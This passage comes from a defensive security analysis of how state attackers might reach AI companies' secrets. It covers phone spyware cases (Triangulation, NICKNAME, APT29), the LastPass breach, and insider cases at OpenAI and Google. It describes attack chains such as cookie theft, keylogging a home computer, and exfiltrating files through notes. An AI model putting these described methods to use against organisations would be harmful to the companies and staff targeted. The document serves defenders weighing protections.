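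Australia's figures show the same shift. Remote purchases made up 52 per cent of card fraud in 2009 and 77 per cent in 2014, according to *Australian payments fraud details and data 2015* (2015) from AusPayNet, the Australian payments industry's association. AusPayNet attributed this to both criminals moving away from chip-protected payments and a general growth in online crime. A share can also rise because other kinds of fraud are falling, so these percentages don't measure how much fraud moved.

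The longest recent series comes from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which collects the figures from its members. The table gives losses in millions of pounds.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 96.3 | 95.1 | 77.2 | 109.8 |
| Remote purchases | 432.3 | 506.4 | 412.5 | 423.5 |
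| Identity theft involving cards | 40.0 | 47.3 | 26.3 | 54.0 |
| All card fraud | 618.1 | 671.4 | 524.5 | 594.9 |
| Cards defrauded (millions) | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Loss per £100 spent on cards | 8.4p | 7.0p | 6.3p | 5.7p |

Card counterfeiting has almost disappeared, and UK Finance credits chip cards, including their adoption in other countries. Criminals still steal nearly as much by card as they did in 2016, but they have to work harder. The average remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance attributes the smaller sums to measures such as one-time passcodes, which criminals now trick customers into revealing.

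Scams in which victims send the money themselves have shifted in a similar way. In 2020, more than half of these losses came from diverted payments, where someone trying to pay a solicitor, for example, pays a criminal instead. By 2025 the share was less than a quarter. Losses from investment, romance and similar scams, in which victims pay the person they meant to pay, rose by 35 per cent that year. Banks can now warn customers when the name on an account doesn't match, but that doesn't help if the customer trusts the criminal. Some of the increase comes from scams that began earlier, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise and report them.

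All these figures are counts of crimes, so they can't establish whether the people who once copied cards are now using stolen numbers online. They do suggest that attackers turn to the route most similar to the one they lost. A remote purchase uses the same stolen card details and takes money from the same accounts as a copied card, but the thief doesn't have to visit a shop.

If a spy wants a researcher's chat messages but can't get into their phone, the closest substitute is often their laptop, which may display the same messages and hold its own session tokens. Bribery is a much more distant substitute because it takes longer and the researcher may report it. A company that hardens phones but neglects laptops should therefore expect attackers to turn to the laptops well before they try bribery.

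### Hijackers after the metal detector

In early 1973, US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors and searching their hand luggage. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, Landes estimated that without mandatory screening, and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place. Screening was not the only change, as courts were also giving hijackers long prison sentences, averaging almost 30 years for those sentenced between 1972 and 1974.

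Landes counted only hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what terrorists did instead. They took quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 and tested whether the counts shifted after six policy changes, including the introduction of metal detectors. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the recent history of every kind of attack helps to predict each one.

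Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. Enders and Sandler also found that stronger protection for embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses: if one type of attack becomes harder, a rational group switches to a similar one.

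The same analysis found that some kinds of attack are complements, meaning they rise and fall together. Incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, although the detectors did not protect embassies. Phone attacks and recruitment would be complements if phone data helps spies recruit.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, summarises a review that pooled five studies of airport screening. On average, stricter screening was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each time period, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. This is close to complete substitution by number of attacks. But the studies are not independent evidence, since four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988. A simple count also gives a hijacked airliner the same weight as the kidnapping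 of one person.

Other hijackers were not terrorists. Some wanted a free trip to Cuba, and others wanted a ransom. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, with especially full information on 828 from before 1986. They used survival analysis to test whether new security measures lengthened the time until the next attempt. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced new attempts overall. When the researchers separated the hijackers by motive, the measures significantly reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones.

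This seems to conflict with Enders and Sandler, who found fewer terrorist hijackings after 1973. But the two teams used different records and asked different statistical questions, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove there was no effect. In both studies, terrorists either carried on hijacking or turned to something else, while many people with weaker motives gave up.

British car thefts followed the same pattern. Police usually recover a car taken for a joyride, but not one stolen for resale, and the proportion of stolen cars that they never recovered grew over the 1970s and 1980s, although insurance fraud accounts for some of these. Webb concludes that steering locks helped reduce casual theft but were less effective against determined thieves.

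Dugan and colleagues also found that successful hijackings close together led to more attempts, while failed ones did not. Earlier research they describe found that each successful American hijacking for ransom prompted an average of two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. A defence that makes attacks fail can therefore prevent later ones. Something similar may apply to a spy agency, which can easily reuse a phone attack that has worked.

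### From thieves to intelligence services

None of these studies followed an intelligence service. A direct test would require a record of a service's attempts, including the failed ones, before and after a defence improved. Services keep those records secret, and victims often don't know they were attacked.

When one route is closed, a state is more likely than a thief to try another route to the same target. A car thief who finds a steering lock can take another car, and a fraudster can take money from any cardholder, but a team ordered to obtain one company's training methods has to try another way into that company. A state also has more options. A criminal who copies cards would have to learn new skills to run romance scams, whereas a large intelligence service already employs phone hackers, recruiters and specialists in breaking into networks. It can also wait longer, because its officers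 are paid a salary in the meantime.

State attackers are therefore closer in commitment to the terrorists than to the joyriders, and the terrorists' record is discouraging for phone hardening. But terrorists generally want attention, and a kidnapping attracts as much of it as a hijacking. A spy usually wants the victim not to know, so a method the victim is likely to notice is a worse replacement for spyware than a kidnapping is for a hijacking.

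When the average theft shrank, card fraudsters made up most of the difference by defrauding more people, an option that a spy lacks. A failed attempt did the fraudsters almost no harm, whereas one failed approach to an engineer could end a spy's campaign.

A state that wants a leading AI model but does not much care whose can choose among several companies, as British thieves could choose among cars. For a government trying to keep the technology out of a rival's hands, the relevant coverage is therefore the share of companies with a leading model that have protected their phones.

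Substitution can also take time. British card criminals moved online after 2004, and the resulting losses grew over several years. German moped theft overtook car theft only a decade after the steering-lock rule. An intelligence service with other teams already in place would probably switch much faster, but it would still have to find a new way in. Recruiting an insider, for example, can take months of building trust. AI methods improve so quickly that a year's delay makes a stolen method worth considerably less to a rival.

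## Phone attacks on record and what they gave the attackers

Intelligence services don't disclose what they do with a hacked phone, so the public record comes from victims and the security firms that examine their devices. It contains much more evidence of what attackers could take than of what they did with it.

### Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky, a Moscow-based cybersecurity company that finds spyware, disclosed in *A matter of triangulation* (2023) that spyware had infected several dozen iPhones belonging to its senior employees. The attackers sent each phone an invisible iMessage with a malicious attachment, which installed the spyware without any action by the owner. The spyware sent the attackers microphone recordings, photos from messaging apps, the phone's location and data about the owner's other activities.

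The company noticed the attack in early 2023, when its office Wi-Fi monitoring picked up odd traffic from employees' iPhones and iPads. Each device contacted Apple's iMessage servers, downloaded a few kilobytes that could have been an attachment, and then exchanged data with a series of unfamiliar servers. The traffic stopped when the device restarted.

Proving what had happened took months. The forensic software available then didn't work on the phones' newer processors, so the investigators studied backups instead. The backups contained neither the spyware, which ran only in the phones' memory, nor the malicious message, which the attackers' code had deleted. The first solid clue was a record of data use by a system process that Apple had retired years earlier. The investigators also had to assume that the attackers were listening through the microphones and reading staff email, so they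 met in person, with phones in airplane mode and sometimes in Faraday bags, which block radio signals.

Each time the attackers reinfected a phone, Kaspersky had another chance to capture part of the attack. It eventually recovered four zero-days and reported them to Apple. ITPro's *Kaspersky traces spyware attack on staff iOS devices back to 2019* dates the start of the campaign to about four years before anyone noticed it.

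Monitoring the office network could also miss the spyware's traffic. In one log entry Kaspersky published, from September 2022, the suspicious process sent and received data only over the mobile network, which the office monitoring could not see. Kaspersky caught the spyware because some of its traffic went over the company's Wi-Fi. An AI company whose staff mostly use mobile data on their phones, or work from home, might never see such traffic on its own network.

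The attacker's identity is still disputed. Fortune (2023) reported that Russia's security service, the FSB, accused American intelligence of hacking iPhones and that the US National Security Agency declined to comment. Kaspersky did not name an attacker. Four zero-days and several years of undetected access suggest a well-funded state.

On the day it disclosed the attack, Kaspersky said the spyware had not affected its business processes or its users' data, and that it was confident it had not been the main target. It also said its investigation had only just begun, so it was too early to be sure of either. Even if both statements are right, the attackers may have heard much of what managers said near their phones. Kaspersky later added that researchers were among the victims. In an AI company, managers and researchers discuss unreleased models and training methods. An engineer faces charges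 of secretly installing a recording device in an OpenAI conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), and an infected phone could record conversations there without an insider's help.

Installing updates promptly would not have prevented the first infections, because no fixes existed. Restarting a phone removed the spyware, but the attackers could infect it again.

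Updates matter more once other attackers get hold of the same tools. In March 2026, Kaspersky (2026) compared the Triangulation code with Coruna, an exploit kit (a package of ready-made attacks), and concluded that Coruna is an updated version of the framework behind Triangulation. One of Coruna's five attacks on the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system, is a newer version of one used against Kaspersky's staff. The other four share the same framework, and the developers wrote two of them after the 2023 disclosure. Triangulation took a very capable attacker to deploy, but attackers now use Coruna indiscriminately. Apple has fixed the flaws, so only phones that haven't been updated are still exposed to the kit.

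### NICKNAME and the disputed link to an AI company

In June 2025 iVerify (2025), an American firm that sells phone security, published evidence of a possible attack on the phones of people in the United States and the European Union who worked with political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.* mentions a single AI company. This is the only case here with a reported connection to an AI company.

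In a sample of 50,000 iPhones, iVerify found a very rare kind of crash in the process that handles iMessage, and only on phones belonging to people it considered extremely high-value targets. The firm traced the crashes to a flaw, which it named NICKNAME, in the feature that lets iPhone users share a name and picture with their contacts. An attacker could probably trigger the flaw by sending a rapid series of changes to those details, with no action by the phone's owner. The flaw would have been only one step in a longer attack, and iVerify did not recover the rest.

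iVerify believes that an attacker targeted six phones. Four had signs associated with the flaw, and the other two showed what the firm called clear signs of a successful break-in. On some phones, message attachments disappeared in bulk about 20 seconds after a crash, which resembles the clean-up after known spyware attacks. One owner, a senior EU government official, received a spyware warning from Apple about a month after the crashes.

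iVerify was open about the gaps. It wrote that its evidence suggested an attack without proving one, and SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* quotes the firm as having "moderate confidence". All the victims had either been earlier targets of Chinese state hackers or had done business or activism that the Chinese Communist Party would care about. The firm called this circumstantial and did not formally blame China.

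Apple rejected the main claim. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, confirmed the flaw existed but said Apple's own data pointed to a conventional software bug, which it had fixed in iOS 18.3. He also said iVerify had not supplied meaningful technical evidence of an attack. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since iVerify sells protection against the kind of attack it described and Apple sells the phones.

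The strength of iVerify's argument depends on who was in its sample. If half of the 50,000 phones belonged to people an intelligence service might want to watch, and an ordinary bug hit four phones at random, all four would belong to such people about one time in 16. If only a fifth of the phones did, that would happen about one time in 600, and chance would be a poor explanation. Such people probably make up a far larger share of a phone-security firm's customers than of a phone shop's. The firm may also look harder at a politician's crash than at anyone else's. The clean-up pattern and Apple's warning are therefore better evidence than the rarity of the crashes, although Apple's warning doesn't identify the attack that prompted it.

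NICKNAME is a plausible but unproven attack on a handful of phones, at least one of which belonged to someone linked to an AI company. The evidence does not show that anyone took an AI company's secrets.

### APT29 and phones without the latest fixes

A campaign that came to light in November 2026 has a much clearer culprit. In *Poisoned Source*, the French cybersecurity company Sekoia attributes it with moderate to high confidence to APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Despite the backing of one of the world's most capable intelligence services, the group used no zero-days. Apple and Google had fixed every flaw it exploited before the campaign began.

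The attackers reached their victims through websites. They added hidden code to real sites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer, an American chemical industry association and a far-right European party. They also built copies of well-known sites, including ones for the 250th anniversary of American independence and a luxury hotel near several British government buildings. For a week from 27 August they reached many more people by altering the visitor-tracking code of Plerdy, a Ukrainian company, which runs on thousands of websites. This changed the pages of every customer who used the code.

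The hidden code collected nearly 400 details about each visitor's phone and browser. If the phone ran an old enough software version, the attackers' server replied with an attack built for that version. What the attack took depended on the phone, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026).

| Phone | What the attack could take |
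|---|---|
| iPhone with iOS 16.7 | Cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites and apps |
| iPhone with iOS 18.5 | Text messages, WhatsApp and Telegram data, saved passwords, contacts, call history, calendar, notes, photos, and files in Apple's cloud storage |
| Android phone with Chrome 139 to 145, except 143 | Browser data, including cookies, and Wi-Fi passwords |

The attack on iOS 18.5 used DarkSword, an iPhone attack kit that a commercial developer probably built. Other groups had already used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia, according to *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026). A month earlier, Helme (2026), in *One Hijacked Analytics Script, and Russian iPhone Exploits on Thousands of Websites*, had found cryptocurrency thieves using the same kit, so the SVR's hackers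 and ordinary criminals were both using it to attack old iPhones.

Lecigne's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes earlier attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. Google, Lecigne's employer, linked them to APT29 with moderate confidence. These attacks also relied on flaws that Apple and Google had already fixed.

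Sekoia could not establish how many phones the attackers broke into, or whether they wanted particular people or as much data as they could get. Websites for the Ukrainian army, special forces and drone makers were among those that loaded the altered code, which suggests some choice of victim. But Helme also found it on the websites of a supermarket chain, a postal company and a small hotel, so the targeting was broad. He counted 33 affected websites, but only among those that happened to be scanned that week.

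The attacks would not have worked on an updated phone, so an AI company whose staff all installed updates within days would have kept a top-tier service out of their phones in this campaign, with almost no expense or effort. In terms of the attack tree, the service gave up on visitors with current phones and took what it could from the rest. It may have pursued some of those with current phones by other means, but there is no sign of that in the campaign itself.

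Updates also protected visitors to sites that their owners had left infected. Helme recorded the code on the chemical association's site on 2 September and found it still infected on 5 November, the day after Sekoia published its findings. The site had therefore exposed its visitors for at least two months.

In the Plerdy episode, the attackers broke into a supplier in order to reach phones, so suppliers and phones are not always alternative routes. An AI company can't inspect every script on every website its staff visit, but it can keep their phones up to date, which blocks the last step of such an attack whichever supplier was compromised.

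### Who gets caught, and what stops them

The APT29 campaign was cheap and easy to detect, and Sekoia found it in mid-October, about six months after the attackers registered its first web addresses. Triangulation, which was expensive and hard to detect, lasted roughly four years. Cheap, easily detected attacks are probably overrepresented in the public record. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's team for responding to cyberattacks, notes that spyware installed by zero-click attacks generally doesn't survive a restart and leaves few traces. The APT29 case therefore doesn't show that states attack only out-of-date phones. An intelligence service that badly wanted one researcher's messages could still use a zero-day on an up-to-date phone.

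The record is also skewed towards victims who speak up. When Apple sent spyware warnings to people in 99 countries in the autumn of 2026, the recipients who went public included a Lebanese filmmaker and the Turkey-based reporter Ragıp Soylu, who said it was his third warning that year, according to *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026). Journalists have good reason to publicise an attack, but an AI researcher who gets the same warning is likely to tell only their employer's security team. The scarcity of public cases from AI companies is therefore weak evidence that their staff aren't being attacked.

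Restricted modes may stop attacks that updates can't. Lockdown Mode blocks most kinds of message attachment, which the Triangulation spyware used to get in, so it might well have stopped that campaign, although Apple introduced the mode only in 2022, some three years after the attacks began. iVerify's chief operating officer, Rocky Cole, told Axios that the mode would likely have prevented the suspected NICKNAME infections. The latest general evidence, from March 2026, gives Apple's assurance about the mode some outside support. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* reports that Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's security lab, and his colleagues had seen no evidence of mercenary spyware compromising an iPhone with the mode on, which is a weaker claim than the headline's "never". His statement carries more weight than Apple's because Amnesty doesn't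 sell iPhones, but both are about commercial spyware and leave open what a state's own hackers can do.

### LastPass: from a home computer to the company's backups

The best-documented case of an attacker reaching company secrets through a personal device involves a desktop computer, not a phone. In 2022 an attacker copied the backup database of LastPass, whose password manager keeps customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the British data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the theft in detail.

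LastPass kept the backups in Amazon's cloud storage. To read them, a thief needed an access key for the storage, an encryption key that LastPass stored in encrypted form among its source code, and a third key to decrypt that encryption key. Only four senior employees had the third key, in their work vaults. Obtaining these secrets would be AND steps in an attack tree, because the thief needed all three.

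The first break-in came through a software developer's company laptop. The attacker got past the login checks by using the developer's access after he had proved his identity. The attacker then copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code, along with technical documents. The copied material included an encrypted copy of the encryption key. LastPass detected the intrusion on 11 August and brought in outside investigators. It believed the key was still safe because the means of decrypting it was stored elsewhere.

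On 12 August an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four employees, a senior engineer in the United States. The attacker exploited a known, high-risk flaw in the installed version of Plex, a program the engineer used privately to stream films and music. By recording the engineer's keystrokes, the attacker learned the master password for the vault. LastPass also required a second proof of identity, but the attacker skipped that step with a stolen cookie that marked the engineer's device as trusted. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work one, as many LastPass staff did, so one password opened both.

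LastPass replaced its storage access keys between 16 and 18 August. On 20 August the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's vault, which would explain why replacing the keys didn't stop the copying. It went on until 22 September. Amazon's systems raised an alert on 15 October, but it went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of people at a sister company, and LastPass's security team didn't learn of it until 2 November.

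The attacker took the email addresses of 1.6 million British LastPass customers and the vaults of 1.2 million. The vaults were still encrypted, apart from website addresses. The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 and found that the company should not have let senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices or link those vaults to their personal ones.

The ICO found that an attacker got the keys to a company's central database by exploiting a flaw in a private streaming program on a home computer the company did not manage. The attacker also needed the encrypted key stolen in the earlier laptop break-in, and the ICO received no evidence confirming that the same people carried out both. If two groups were involved, one must have obtained what the other had stolen.

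LastPass said the attacker targeted the engineer because of the security controls around its data centres, according to Computer Weekly. This is rare testimony about substitution, and it matches what the theory predicts. But LastPass was inferring the attacker's motives, and it had an interest in praising the defences that had held.

LastPass customers could open their vaults from a mobile app, and spyware that fully controls a phone can capture what its owner types and copy its stored cookies. Attackers could therefore have used a phone with a work vault on it as they used the engineer's computer, though this is a small inference. Phones are harder to break into than a home computer running an old version of Plex, and a company can avoid the problem entirely by keeping its most powerful keys off phones.

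LastPass banned linked vaults in May 2023. It finished giving every employee a company-owned mobile device, with a ban on unapproved business use of personal ones, at the end of 2024, more than two years after the theft. An AI company that wanted to cover all its staff might need about as long unless it started with the few people who hold the most important keys.

### Stolen logins

The APT29 hackers took cookies even from the older iPhones, where they took little else. A cookie can contain a session token, and the hackers evidently thought cookies alone were worth collecting. It is unknown whether they went on to open anyone's work accounts.

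At LastPass, an attacker did use a stolen cookie to get past the second identity check. Because a state has stolen cookies from phones, there is a strong inference that a state could get into company systems this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned employers in 2021, in guidance that the ICO quotes, that a compromised personal device could expose whatever its browser displays and the login tokens it stores.

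An attacker could also use a hacked phone to approve a login, but none of these cases includes an example. The closest is the LastPass laptop, where the attacker waited for the developer to pass the identity check and then used his access. The same should be possible on a phone that receives login codes or prompts. A physical security key would protect against stolen codes, but once a user has logged in on the phone itself, an attacker can still copy the session token. Shorter sessions and keeping sensitive apps off the phone address that risk more directly.

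Attackers also get logins without touching a phone. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, describes emails meant to steal access to the cloud accounts of American policy researchers working on AI. The senders pretended to be prominent people the researchers might trust. The security firm Proofpoint identified the campaign and linked it to China. Hardening a phone against spyware doesn't stop someone from entering a password on a fake page, but it does deprive attackers of private messages they could use in their next approach. The nearest thing to a documented example of such use is the suspected Russian use of an activist's iPhone data.

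### Private conversations

Poland has the most extensive official inquiry into what a government did with hacked phones. Its previous government used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against political opponents. Prosecutors said on 1 December 2026 that they had charged nine people over its use (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

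The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, then alleged that Bogdan Święczkowski, a former national prosecutor, had requested surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician who had turned against the governing party. Święczkowski allegedly demanded the recordings and received weekly reports on Giertych's private conversations, including legally privileged matters. Żurek also named the deputy prime minister and members of Tusk's family as targets.

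These are accusations by one political camp against another, Tusk counts himself among the victims, and charges don't prove guilt. As Starks reports them, the allegations are that officials listened to private conversations and read reports on them, not that anyone used the material to threaten Giertych or damage his reputation. The Polish case is therefore evidence that a government can get confidential legal discussions from a phone week after week, but weaker evidence that it will go on to use someone's secrets as pressure.

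A spy who threatens an engineer with messages from the engineer's own phone reveals that someone has hacked it. If the engineer reports the threat, the company learns of both the phone attack and the recruitment attempt. A careful intelligence service might prefer to use the messages to decide whom to approach and what to offer, without revealing that it has them. It could also publish them. Messages about an AI company's internal quarrels or legal worries could embarrass it during a lawsuit or a negotiation, and leaking them doesn't require recruiting an engineer.

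Spyware vendors may also be able to see what their customers collect, in which case an AI researcher's messages could reach people outside the government that ordered the attack. Tusk alleged that NSO Group had full access to the material Pegasus collected in Poland. NSO has long denied having such access. Amnesty International told Starks that the company's internal documents show it running the systems that deliver the spyware and monitoring its customers' systems. An earlier Amnesty investigation found signs that Intellexa, which makes the rival spyware Predator, could connect remotely to its customers' systems.

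### Finding the right engineer

The attackers in two of these cases could collect much of what an intelligence recruiter would want to know. The attack on iOS 18.5 could copy contacts, call history, calendars, notes and private chats, and the Triangulation spyware could also collect microphone recordings and location. An intelligence service could use a few months of such data to work out who reports to whom and who has stopped getting along.

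Nobody has published a case in which an intelligence service hacked a phone, used the data to find a discontented employee and recruited them. The claim that phone data helps recruitment rests on what the data contains and on common sense about how recruiters work. It may well be true even without a published case, because services have every reason to hide one and a recruited insider may never learn how the recruiter found them.

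The LastPass breach comes closest to showing why this knowledge matters, although nobody there was bribed. Only four people had the decryption key, and the attacker reached one of them. The documents and source code from the developer's laptop may have shown the attacker whom to target, but job titles on a public networking site may have been enough. The senders of the fake emails to AI policy researchers seem to have needed only public information, since they just had to know which prominent names their targets would recognise.

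The value of phone data to a recruiter is therefore still a guess. The invented figures for recruitment assume that hacking a phone first raises the chance of success from 0.15 to 0.25, and no public evidence settles whether the real difference is that large or close to zero. Phone data probably helps most when it reveals things people share only in private, such as a debt, an affair or a plan to leave.

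### Model weights

None of these cases connects a hacked phone to stolen model weights, and no such case appears to be public. NICKNAME, the one case linked to an AI company, doesn't establish that anything was stolen. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, given how long Kaspersky took to find spyware on its own managers' phones.

The LastPass breach is the closest precedent for a theft of model weights. A handful of employees held the keys to a large store of data in the cloud. An attacker obtained the keys through one employee's personal device and copied data for about a month before anyone noticed. A company that protected its weights in the same way would be open to the same attack, and the device could as easily be a phone. At RAND's higher security levels, limits on copying and outgoing data should stop the attack at a later step, so stolen keys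 would still help the attacker but would not be enough.

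## Insider, supplier and network attacks on AI companies

A state that can't read an engineer's phone may still be able to recruit the engineer, tamper with software the company uses or break into the servers that hold its email. Attackers have taken each of these routes into technology companies, including some that build AI. Public records of these attacks are more detailed than those of phone spyware, because insiders can be prosecuted and the law often requires companies to report the theft of customers' data.

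### The recorder behind the television at OpenAI

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company found that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. People meeting in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

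On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him, according to SecurityWeek. Prosecutors say security cameras filmed him on several dates near a room he had no authority to enter. They have charged him only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years. He denies the charge, and his lawyer called the arrest a surprise (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

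The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of the preparations. Alfozan allegedly asked one of OpenAI's AI agents which meeting rooms the leadership used and where they met outside partners, information that an employee could ask for but an outsider would have struggled to get. He allegedly used his wife's ChatGPT account to research how to build the recorder, which saved sound to a memory card. He is also accused of altering the recorder so that no data passed between it and the television.

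A recorder that only saves to a card is useless until someone collects the card. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* includes a camera image, dated 5 October, of a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. By then OpenAI had known about the recorder for five days. Whoever planted it had already risked being filmed, and collecting the recordings meant taking that risk again.

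The alleged link to Saudi Arabia rests mostly on messages and travel. Prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly invited him to join a Saudi AI project. Alfozan replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Alfozan's family had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and infant son left without him, on tickets that a Saudi military official allegedly bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

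These allegations would fit a state operation, but also an engineer who wanted a better job back home and hoped to arrive with something valuable. The court has not decided which explanation is closer to the truth, or whether he planted the recorder at all.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail on 19 October, after questioning an offer by the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to pay his entire bond. On 24 November, Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The next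 day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. A hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial should start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

Hardened phones would not have kept a recorder out of the room, nor would they have stopped an employee from photographing a document, because the alleged thief was the phone's user.

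### A hacked phone in the same meeting

The recorder is good evidence that the insider route is open, but it is also a reason to protect phones. An executive's phone on the conference table could have recorded the same discussions, and the spyware found on Kaspersky's iPhones sent back microphone recordings. A spy using that method would not have needed to know which room to bug, pass any cameras or come back for a memory card, and nobody in California would have risked arrest.

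This is an inference. Nobody has published evidence that an attacker hacked an OpenAI executive's phone, and it isn't public whether executives took their phones into that room. It also applies only to an attacker who has the tools, such as a government that owns or rents spyware. An engineer acting alone almost certainly can't break into an up-to-date iPhone, so phone security wouldn't affect that person's choice of method.

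The phone has further advantages for such a government. Its owner carries it into other rooms, cars and homes, and it might stay infected for months, whereas OpenAI found the recorder after two days. That one case doesn't show that companies usually find hidden recorders, since undiscovered ones never lead to court cases. But a recorder is a physical object that cameras or colleagues might spot. If hardened phones pushed a state from spyware to planted recorders, it would need someone inside the building and would be using a method that is easier to detect.

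Keeping phones out of sensitive meetings would protect those meetings from phone spyware without relying on any phone setting. Guarding against a planted recorder requires searching the room and controlling who can enter it. A company worried about eavesdropping on its executives needs both protections.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired in 2019, copied confidential documents for about a year, starting in May 2022. The documents described the specialised chips Google uses to train its AI models and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together as one supercomputer.

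He had access to the material, so he didn't have to break into anything. He copied text into the notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, because he was no longer moving Google's original files. While he was in China, another employee scanned his entry badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work in the United States.

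Google noticed a later upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted the files as a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. He then resigned. Google learned only after he resigned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. The company then searched its network records and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one.

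In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of trade-secret theft. He had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and written that he wanted to help China match the best computing infrastructure elsewhere. The case depended on whom he meant to benefit, so prosecutors did not need to prove that an intelligence officer had recruited or directed him. From the public account, he seems more like an ambitious founder than an agent.

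Phone hardening would have made no difference to Ding's theft, because he used a company laptop and his own login to take documents of a kind that staff keep on computers. Limiting who can open a document, or flagging an employee who copies from hundreds of them, addresses this kind of theft directly. These measures also hamper a spy who has stolen an employee's login through a phone, because the spy can see only what that employee can see.

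Ding's case shows how little a determined insider needs, but not how easily a foreign service can find one on the right team at the right time.

### Employees whom a government recruits or sends

In one proven case of a state recruiting staff at an American technology company, a jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had accepted money and a luxury watch and looked up private details of the Saudi government's critics. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who had looked up data on thousands of accounts in 2015. Twitter confronted him that December, and the next day he flew to Saudi Arabia, out of reach of American courts. Abouammo's conviction is not evidence about Alfozan, whom prosecutors have not charged with acting for a foreign government.

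The Saudis did not need to hack Abouammo's phone to find him, because his job was to deal with people like them. This weakens the argument that phone data is essential to recruitment. Many AI researchers are also easy to approach, since they publish under their own names, speak at conferences and often receive job offers, some from state-backed companies. Phone data might still help a recruiter choose among them.

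A government can also try to place its own people on the payroll. North Korea has done this on a large scale, mainly to earn money. In June 2025 American prosecutors described a scheme in which North Korean workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Helpers in the United States received the company laptops and kept them running at home, so that the workers could operate them from abroad and appear to be in the country. One employer was a California defence contractor that developed AI-powered equipment. Someone overseas opened its technical files, some of which were under export control.

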